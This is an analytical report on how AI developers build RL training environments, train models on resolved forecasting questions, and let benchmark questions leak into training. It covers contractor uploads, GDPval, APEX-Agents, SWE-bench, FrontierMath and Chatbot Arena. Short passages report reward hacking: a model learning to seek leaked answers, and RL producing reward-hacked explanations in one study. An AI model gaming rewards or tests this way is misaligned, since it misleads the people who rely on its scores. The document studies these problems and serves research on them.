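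Developers can also build environments from real work that people have done in their jobs. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors for files from their current and previous jobs. According to Storyboard18, a news site, they wanted the files themselves, not summaries, and the request covered Word documents, PDFs, spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that contractors also had to supply the original request for the work. These materials provide much of an environment, since the original request becomes the instruction and the finished file gives the grader an example of a good answer.

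OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information before uploading documents and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Lawyers warned that this leaves each contractor to decide what is confidential. An employer normally owns the documents its staff write at work, so the bank analyst may have no right to upload her memo. Deleting the packaging company's name wouldn't solve this, because the bank's lending rules and its way of assessing borrowers may also be confidential.

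News accounts differ on what the files are for. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026) describes an effort to test models, while Outlook Business mentions both training and evaluation. The same file could serve either purpose, and a contractor could not tell which one OpenAI chose.

Companies also build copies of business software such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, in which a model can practise without touching real accounts. Some software owners cooperate. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, has a partnership with Anthropic, though Barber and Denain say only that such partners probably help to build environments. Other owners make copying harder. Google has reduced how fast outsiders can scrape products such as Gmail, according to Kourabi and Patel.

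Old company archives are another possible source. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups for their private code, but they name no examples. The code would be useful because a project's history contains both problems and solutions. The public dataset SWE-rebench shows how such histories can be turned into tasks. Its builders started with 450,000 proposed code changes and kept those where at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, and where nothing else broke. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, or about 5%. A bank's archive of credit memos has no equivalent of those tests, although it may record which borrowers later defaulted.

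Finally, companies can use their products' logs. Kourabi and Patel say that carefully selected user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, another coding tool, to train competitive models without a large developer's resources. A log of the credit memo would contain the request, the files, the model's draft and any corrections the analyst wrote. A correction such as "take out the insurance payout" would supply the first line of the rubric.

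Disputes over these materials are hard to settle. A judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had benefited from trade secrets taken by former xAI employees, because xAI hadn't alleged facts linking OpenAI's conduct to the theft or shown that OpenAI had received the secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that if the claim had survived, xAI would have faced the harder problem of proving that OpenAI had used the secrets. A bank would face the same problem if its memo became a training task with new names and figures.

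Suppliers are also a weak point, because they may hold both professionals' files and developers' training plans. Mercor had a security breach in late March 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely. Mercor described the effect on customer and contractor data as "very limited", according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, and OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers.

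### GDPval and APEX

The best-known tests of professional work contain most of what a training environment needs. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations turned their actual work into tasks. Each of the 1,320 tasks includes a request, usually with reference files, and an expert's finished work. Other experts reviewed each task an average of five times. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours.

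OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 tasks and kept the other 1,100 private. In the first results, experts rated work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the human version 47.6% of the time. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%, according to Kourabi and Patel.

GDPval's grading is poorly suited to training. Experts compare two pieces of work without knowing who made them, and each comparison takes over an hour. Scoring 64 attempts at each of the 220 public tasks would take more than 14,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time, but a model trained against it could learn to exploit its mistakes. A developer would probably do better to write a rubric for each task. OpenAI has the private tasks and the means to train on them, but that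 isn't evidence that it has done so.

APEX-Agents is much closer to a ready-made training set. Mercor published all 480 original tasks with their files, rubrics and model answers, under a licence that allows reuse. It also released the software for running them, which Vidgen and colleagues describe as infrastructure for "RL environments". Confusingly, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* states both that the whole dataset is public and that the full task set stays private so that nobody can train models on it. For an earlier benchmark, which also covers doctors' work, Mercor kept the 400 test cases private and released 100 separate examples (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Productivity Index*).

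The best model completed 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks in January 2026. By late October, Mercor's *APEX newsletter* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4%, ahead of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 with 75.5%. Some of the increase comes from the September revision, which kept 240 tasks and made them clearer, so the January and October scores aren't directly comparable.

Mercor also sells more than 50,000 ready-made training tasks in over 30 fields, including tasks in the same format as APEX-Agents. In January, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) reported that training on fewer than 1,000 of Mercor's tasks had nearly doubled an open model's score on the benchmark. In September, Mercor trained a larger open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 1,928 tasks, and its score rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor says the training set contained none of the benchmark's worlds or prompts.

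This gives Mercor an obvious conflict of interest, because a developer that does badly on the benchmark can buy tasks from the same company to improve its score. Even if none of those tasks appear in the benchmark, they could teach a model the habits of Mercor's experts and graders as well as professional skills. But Qwen kept most of its improvement when Mercor replaced the office tools with a coding interface, and it also did better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work that other researchers built. Its scores on two tests of expert knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Mercor released the trained model, so others can check these scores.

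### Environments built by agents

Cursor used AI agents running on an earlier model to do much of the work of building environments for Grok 4.5. Its engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would otherwise have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The company needed problems that even leading models failed, because Grok could no longer learn from the older ones.

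Cursor doesn't give the number of environments, their cost or the share that its engineers rejected, so outsiders can't judge how well this worked. Quality is a concern. One researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many builders use AI to copy websites, and that the copies are buggy and useless for training.

Agents can't easily supply the expert judgement behind a task. For the credit memo, an agent could invent fifty borrowers, write their accounts and hide a different one-off payment in each. But someone who understands lending has to decide that such payments don't count and that a ratio of 1.1 is too low. If that person is wrong, the agents will repeat the mistake in all fifty cases.

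### Do developers still need usage data?

Environments reduce the need for large volumes of logs, such as every conversation between a bank and its assistant, because a developer can buy tasks or have agents create thousands of variations. It can also train a model on office work without any users, as Mercor did with Qwen.

But a few real workflows may become more valuable, because they show what people ask for. Cursor compared public coding benchmarks with CursorBench, the test built from its own engineers' sessions. A typical CursorBench request was 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks. Yet the CursorBench tasks required changes to a median of 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two of the public benchmarks. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in GDPval, where each request includes the full context that a professional would normally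 have to work out. They found that models do worse when given less context.

A session can therefore be worth far more as a template for a task than as training text. In the earlier example, the free tokens that OpenAI offers for sharing API traffic were worth at most $1,416 a month, less than the price of one expensive task. If a toolmaker's traffic contained even one good idea for a task each month, OpenAI might recover most of what it gave away, though it would still have to pay someone to write the grader.

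This also changes which assistants are useful sources of training data. Jin and colleagues found that variety among users helps, so small professional tools are a poor source of ordinary conversation data. But a tool with three hundred credit analysts could be a better source of templates than a chatbot with millions of casual users. The evidence for this comes mainly from coding, where tests can confirm that a reconstructed task works, and it may not carry over to strategic advice.

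## Are forecasting and research evaluations used as training targets?

Writing a rubric is the most expensive part of building an RL environment, and forecasting questions don't need one because forecasts can be scored against actual outcomes. Several research teams have trained models on thousands of resolved questions, and some have released the questions for others to train on. There is much less public evidence about whether the largest developers train their general models this way.

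### Why honest probabilities score best

Most of these studies base the reward on the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$ for a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ of 1 or 0, and training tries to make it as small as possible. Suppose the true chance of a port closure is 0.7. On average, a forecast of $p$ will score

$$0.7(1-p)^2+0.3p^2=0.21+(p-0.7)^2.$$

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 has a worse expected score of 0.25. Overstating or understating the chance always worsens the expected score, so a model does best by reporting its actual estimate. Rewarding it only for picking the right side wouldn't encourage accurate probabilities, since forecasts of 51% and 99% would get the same reward.

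A single outcome doesn't reliably show which forecast is better, though. If the port closes, which happens seven times in ten, the 0.9 forecast scores better than the honest 0.7 forecast by 0.08. The honest forecast scores better on average only because the 0.9 forecast does worse by 0.32 when the port stays open.

GRPO, a widely used RL method, erases that difference because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the step that Cursor leaves out. If one attempt forecasts 0.7 and another 0.9, the better-scoring one always gets +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their scores. When the event has a 70% chance of happening, the 0.9 forecast gets +1 seven times in ten and −1 three times in ten, an average of +0.4, so training makes the model overconfident.

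Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a general version of this result. With many attempts per question, the division pulls the model away from the true chance $q_k$ of each outcome and towards a value proportional to

$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is how much the attempts' scores would vary if outcome $k$ happened. In their experiments, the division made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its favourite outcome was right. A developer that added forecasting questions to an RL system tuned for mathematics could miss the problem if it checked only accuracy.

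### Learning from a prediction market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date, and rewarded its forecast based on the Brier score. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each because a second pass let it memorize the outcomes.

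With standard GRPO, the model was overconfident, as expected. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, that share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for these faults. They also tried ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and skips the division. In a second round, they added about 100,000 questions generated automatically by Lightning Rod Labs, where three of the team work.

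They tested the models on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
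| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training clearly improved the model, but its lead over o1, a much larger model, is less certain. The ReMax version's lead of 0.011 was statistically significant, while the other version's lead of 0.010 was not. Both versions remained far behind the market. In a simulation, bets based on the ReMax forecasts still made $52 on an outlay of $433, mostly on questions where the market was close to 50%.

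Mantic, a forecasting company, applied a similar method to a larger model. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the company trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Training added only 3 points when Mantic left out its prepared research and its tools for building a forecast.

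This result may be flawed because the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. A training question about an event in the autumn could teach the model something about the situation that spring. Mantic says the test questions were unseen, but doesn't mention removing training questions about later events. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by making every test forecast later than the last training outcome.

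### Making questions from the news

Prediction markets supply a limited number of questions, and most have yes-or-no answers. A model that reasons badly will still get many of these right, and training then rewards the bad reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead used one model to turn news articles into questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. A second model checked the questions, chose the best one from each article and removed clues to the answer.

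The researchers started with 248,321 articles and about 745,000 draft questions, and kept 52,183 questions after filtering. More than 40% of the questions chosen at an intermediate stage contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which the team had removed only the clues to the answer. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports that training directly on the raw questions lowers performance.

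Chandak and colleagues also needed to change the reward. Under the original reward, the model gives an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer is right, and earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. If the model has a 10% chance of being right and states 10% confidence, its expected reward is only 0.01, barely more than it would get for answering "Unknown". A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly.

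The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, has eight billion parameters but got a better Brier-type score than OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on 302 new questions. Chandak and colleagues released the model, code and training questions.

A developer can make tens of thousands of forecasting questions from the news without any users, and can make new ones whenever it releases a model that already knows the old answers. This weakens the case that a forecasting tool's own questions would improve a general model much. The analyst's questions would add most on subjects that get little news coverage, such as a particular supplier or a small port. But outsiders may not be able to find out what happened in those cases, so the developer would need the toolmaker to supply the outcomes too.

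### Agents that search for evidence

In the studies so far, separate software collected the evidence and the model only weighed it. More recent work also trains the model to search, which makes the forecaster more like an autonomous agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gave small models a tool for reading past versions of Wikipedia pages, or news summaries.

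*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) is a set of Polymarket questions with a dated news archive, designed for both testing and training. Ye and colleagues used it to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open general model with 106 billion parameters, to search the archive, read articles and run calculations. The model forecast each event on several dates, using only the news available by each date, so 1,028 events produced 3,965 training tasks.

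The trained model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 test events. Giving every option equal probability would score 0.771. (These scores are higher than the earlier ones because they add up the errors for every option.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 in its stronger setting. The crowd still did better than the trained model, giving the true outcome about 1.5 times as much probability on a geometric average.

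Ye and colleagues also measured improvements in search and judgement separately. They gave the original and trained models the same articles, and the trained one scored about 0.06 better. They then gave other models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the articles each version had found. These models scored better with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, though the trained model had also learned to find evidence that was useful to other models.

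Training on repeated forecasts of the same event helped. With only one date per event, training on the same 1,028 events gave a score of 0.668. A toolmaker whose users return to the same question every week could therefore get several training tasks from it, and its 500 resolved questions would be about half the number of events used here.

### A lead of 0.002

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model could search the web up to three times per question, read pages and look up financial data. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on soft-Brier, which counts a missing forecast as 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools. Afifi and colleagues conclude that their model beats every leading model they tested.

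The lead over Opus is almost certainly too small to mean anything. They give no confidence interval for it, but Turtel and colleagues' results provide a rough yardstick. With 1,265 questions, the boundary of statistical significance lay between leads of 0.010 and 0.011. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 265 the boundary would be about

$$0.0105\times\sqrt{\frac{1265}{265}}\approx0.023.$$

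If the scores vary about as much in both studies, the lead would have to be more than ten times as large, or the test would need around 35,000 questions. Even these figures may be too low, because many of the questions concern the same few political events and aren't independent.

Both models also did worse than a program that always answers 50%, which would score 0.25. A model that refused every question would also score 0.25, because of how the score treats missing forecasts. The crowd scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues emphasise the 104 questions on which the crowd was least sure, where their model's lead over Opus grew to 0.007. But both models did worse on those questions, with theirs scoring 0.274 and Opus 0.281, and the larger lead is no more convincing because the sample is smaller.

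The search tool may be part of the problem. In a published example, two of Opus's three searches returned nothing, and a filter blocked the model from reading a Wikipedia page. The models may have made overconfident guesses from poor evidence.

The results on answer rate and calibration are more solid. After training, the model answered nearly every question, up from 79%, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. It performed about as well as Opus 4.5, an older model by then, at roughly 5% of the cost. Afifi and colleagues published the questions, the environment and records of every test run, so any developer can train on them.

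### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers usually train and test models on past questions. They try to hide everything that came later, but some of it often leaks through. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of leaks. The table combines its examples with remedies from the training studies.

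| How the answer gets out | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model already knows it | GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, seemed to know about a meeting that November when prompted differently | Use only events after the model's release |
| A search returns later text | A search limited to January–September 2024 found a page that mentioned October's Nobel Peace Prize | Search a fixed archive with reliable dates |
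| The search engine ranks pages with hindsight | A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages on US electoral politics | Use an older or simpler search method |
| The choice of questions reveals it | In 2025, a resolved question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 could only have the answer no | Use only questions where every answer could be known by then |
| The question contains it | Chandak and colleagues' draft questions often included the answer | Rewrite or discard the question |

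*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, removed results and sentences with dates after the cutoff, and used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to judge whether each remaining result revealed the answer. Stricter filters let fewer answers through but also remove legitimate evidence. Chandak and colleagues accepted that tradeoff when they excluded all news from the last month before each outcome.

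Leaked answers in training encourage reward hacking, because the model can learn to look for them. Such a model might do well on the question about the analyst's port during training by finding pages updated after the closure, but no such pages will exist when she asks about a port next spring.

Paleka and colleagues also showed that leaks affected published work. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that came close to the crowd's accuracy. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved ahead of schedule, so a forecaster who knew the questions had been selected because they had resolved could infer the answers to these. That is too few to explain the whole result. In another team's dataset of yes-or-no questions made from news, simple classifiers reached over 80% accuracy by exploiting patterns in the questions.

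Forecasting scores can be misleading even without leaks. If dozens of questions depend on one election, a model that confidently predicts a win for one candidate has about an even chance of scoring very well. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the best score may be choosing the luckiest model. Testing over several separate periods would help.

Two of the critics, Goel and Geiping, later helped build OpenForecaster, which follows several of their recommendations. They had worried that training on one event could reveal the outcome of another, for example if a question about who won an election came before one about who won the primaries. But Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

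### Live tests and ForecastBench

A live test solves most of these problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, does this continuously, so Epoch AI sees no risk that the answers will end up in training data. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from public databases.

A developer can still train a model for a specific benchmark. Paleka and colleagues found that ForecastBench's database questions followed a few templates, and that about half of all questions in an early version came from one database of armed conflicts. Anyone could apply the same templates to past data to produce thousands of practice questions with known answers. Training on these questions wouldn't be contamination, but it might make the model better at extrapolating conflict statistics without making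 it a better judge of unfamiliar events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models, including some from xAI and Google DeepMind, are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. This leaderboard allows fine-tuning and other additions, so a high rank doesn't show how a developer trained its general model.

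Critics also dispute the claim of parity. Good Judgment, which runs a commercial superforecasting service, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. Dominus (2026) complains in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, that entrants receive the market price for market questions, and that none of the 527 had reliably beaten it by August 2026.

Training can run into the same problem. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the market price, every model moved towards the crowd's forecast and none reliably beat it. Removing the price worsened each model's performance several times more than training improved it. A developer who left prices in the training data would probably teach the model to copy them, which is useless for forecasts about the analyst's port if nobody is betting on it.

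### Training on research judgement

Some judgements about research can also be checked against outcomes. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. They took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, mostly in language processing, and used a model to describe each idea without its name or results.

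After supervised fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 77.1% of 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Another version, trained with RL to explain its choices, reached 71.35%. Mule and colleagues first fine-tuned that version on examples of reasoning, because RL alone had led to reward hacking and incomplete explanations. They report accuracy of only 20% to 30% before training, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The original model was therefore probably failing at more than scientific judgement, which makes GPT-5 the better comparison.

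The training and test sets contain different ideas, but both come from the same leaderboards and years, so the model may have learned which kinds of method tend to win on particular benchmarks. Mule and colleagues report that some of the skill carries over to other fields and to pairs collected by another team, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole gain. Winning on a benchmark is also a narrow measure of research success.

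They released their dataset, including the training pairs. They also intend the model to filter ideas for automated research systems. This makes the usual distinction between assistants and agents hard to maintain, because scientists and agents can both use the model to identify promising experiments.

Research reports are harder to use as training targets than forecasts, because they have no outcome to check. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts for this reason. A developer can instead grade reports with a rubric, and could train directly on the rubrics Mercor published with APEX-Agents.

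Web browsing tests are easier to grade when the answer is a short fact that is hard to find. OpenAI's BrowseComp, for example, has short answers that a program can compare with the model's. OpenAI released it as a test in encrypted form, without a separate training set. Withholding a training set mostly protects the particular questions, because a developer can still write new ones by starting from an obscure fact and working backwards. The forecasting environments from Afifi and colleagues and *Forecast-Dojo* supply browsing tasks for training along with the test.

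### What the largest developers disclose

None of this shows that a leading general model was trained on forecasting or research judgement. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists its data sources as public information, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, and says that its reasoning models learn through RL. That description would be accurate whether or not the RL included forecasting questions. The EU's disclosure form doesn't help much either, because it mainly covers where data came from rather than which skills developers used it to train.

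Mantic wrote in March 2026 that, to its knowledge, the off-the-shelf models that win forecasting tournaments had not been explicitly trained to forecast. Mantic follows the field closely, but it can't observe how other companies train their models, and it benefits if customers believe specialised training helps.

The size of the gains is some indirect evidence that OpenAI had not already trained these models heavily on such tasks. If it had trained gpt-oss-120b heavily on forecasting, another 10,000 questions would probably not have raised the model's score by seven points. Similarly, an eight-billion-parameter model would probably not have beaten GPT-5 at predicting research results if GPT-5 had been trained heavily to do so. But these models date from 2025, and developers have had time since then to act on the published work.

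*AlphaBet* has eight authors, six of whom work at Amazon, and the lead researcher did the work as an intern there. Amazon builds its own general models, so it has the means to train them with this method. The work shows that a large developer is interested in the method, though the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, not an Amazon model.

### Does the skill carry over?

The best evidence of wider benefits is from Chandak and colleagues. Training on forecasting questions also improved calibration on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test scientific and general reasoning. None of these tests involves predicting the future, so the model apparently learned something general about how much confidence to assign to its answers. A developer could use this to make the model say "I don't know" more often when it would otherwise make up an answer.

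However, training can improve a model's calibration without adding to its knowledge. It is also unclear how much a leading model would gain, since it may already be better calibrated than the eight-billion-parameter model was.

Skills don't always carry over even between kinds of forecasting. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForecaster method, its score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 (lower is better) on FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on *Forecast-Dojo*. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. The model likely did worse on *Forecast-Dojo* in part because the method trains it on articles chosen in advance. When it had to find its own articles, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training, and so had less evidence.

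Models that reason well don't always forecast well, according to the title of *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). This gives developers a reason to train on forecasting directly instead of expecting the skill to emerge from training on mathematics and code.

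## How do test questions reach training data?

A general model can learn from a test in four ways. The developer may collect web pages that contain the questions, which is direct contamination. It may build practice tasks that imitate the test's format. It may have privileged access to the questions because it paid for them. Or it may receive them as ordinary traffic when somebody runs the test on its model.

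### Fixes the models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code, but not the tests that check its repair. The projects are public, so the real fixes are on the web, where AI developers collect training text.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents an audit of the benchmark. One early sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this setting around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from the release notes.

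OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to try different prompts, while another model judged how much each answer revealed. All three models could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details from the bug reports. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the corrected line of code when given only a task's ID.

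OpenAI's audit shows that contamination affects models from several developers. It doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized, so readers can't tell how many points contamination adds to a score. OpenAI did find evidence that models are more likely to solve problems they were trained on.

The audit also found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed. Many of the tests check for a detail that the bug report leaves out, so they reject correct solutions. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply that detail, so contamination probably helps most on badly written problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. But OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

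Private tests can be contaminated too. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to its Grok 4.5 announcement that the model's training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' coding sessions, so the snapshot probably contained some of the code that Grok has to change in the test. Cursor acknowledged that this gave Grok an advantage, though it was unclear how large. It left the CursorBench score out of its results and removed the snapshot from the training data for future models. Outsiders could hardly have found this mistake, because Cursor controlled both the test and much of the training data.

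### Practising on lookalikes

A developer can prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. SWE-bench is easy to imitate because anyone can apply its method to other bug fixes on GitHub. SWE-rebench, built this way, has over forty times as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified. A model can use these tasks to practise reading bug reports, finding the faulty code and passing hidden tests.

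Some tests come with public questions for practice. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few examples. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic discloses that it trained the model on the public puzzles. The model scored 80.0% on private ones. It scored 37.6% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, for which Anthropic did no specific training. The second test is also harder, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of practice. But someone who sees only the 80% might mistake it for the model's performance on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

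Imitation probably contributes more to spillover than contamination does. A model that memorises one bug fix scores higher without becoming much more useful, whereas training on thousands of similar tasks can teach it to fix bugs. A developer would need to see only a few of a toolmaker's forecasting questions to imitate them.

### Steering by the score

A test can also shape a model that never trains on its questions or on anything like them. For example, a developer might train two small models, one with extra news and the other with extra mathematics, and run both on the toolmaker's questions. If the model trained on extra news does better, the developer adds more news to the next model's training data and tests again. After fifty rounds, the test has influenced much of the training recipe.

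Some of the resulting improvement will be real, because the developer has learned what helps with forecasting. The rest will be due to chance, because the developer picked the best of many scores. A developer can do all of this without breaking a promise not to train on the test, and the dispute over FrontierMath was partly about this.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, included an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support.

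*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post that brought the matter to wider attention, reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems hadn't known OpenAI was paying for them. Some had apparently assumed that only Epoch AI would have the questions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the lack of transparency was a mistake. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions, and said it had agreed verbally not to train on them.

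Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The page doesn't mention the verbal agreement about training.

The two accounts also differ on what Epoch AI was allowed to disclose. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the work and what data the funder received. According to the later page, Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the project.

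There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the company denied using them to guide o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on unseen problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because nobody could check it and developers often train on test data without noticing.

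Other commenters were more worried that a company could use the test to guide its model development. A company that holds the questions and answers can test dozens of small experimental models a week, while its rivals might get one score for each finished model. Some contributors may have thought they were helping the public notice dangerous progress, and would not have wanted to help a developer speed it up.

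Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began preparing a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions prevents OpenAI from training on them by accident, but OpenAI could still have its own staff or models solve the problems. With only 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the holdout would reveal only a large advantage on the other problems.

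FrontierMath's "private" label can still mislead, because it means only that the public can't see the problems. Epoch AI applies it to 290 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers, but Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. OpenAI also ran its own tests of o3 without Epoch AI's involvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have got different results because it used more computing power, better supporting software or a different subset of problems.

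### What running a test gives away

Running a test on a developer's model sends the developer the questions, even if nobody has published or sold the test. If the toolmaker sends five hundred forecasting questions in one afternoon, all in the same format, they will be easy to recognise in the logs.

It is unknown whether developers search their logs for test questions, and no public case seems to settle it. One participant in the FrontierMath discussion guessed that the odds were at least 2 to 1 against OpenAI doing so, citing the bad publicity, its internal privacy rules and the risk that an employee would object.

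Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, openly sends its test questions to developers. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt the model gets. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask for the data and gets only 20% of it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Companies that test more versions receive more data. When Cohere entered three private versions of a model instead of one, its share of the prompts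 rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues tested how much such data helps by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

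| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

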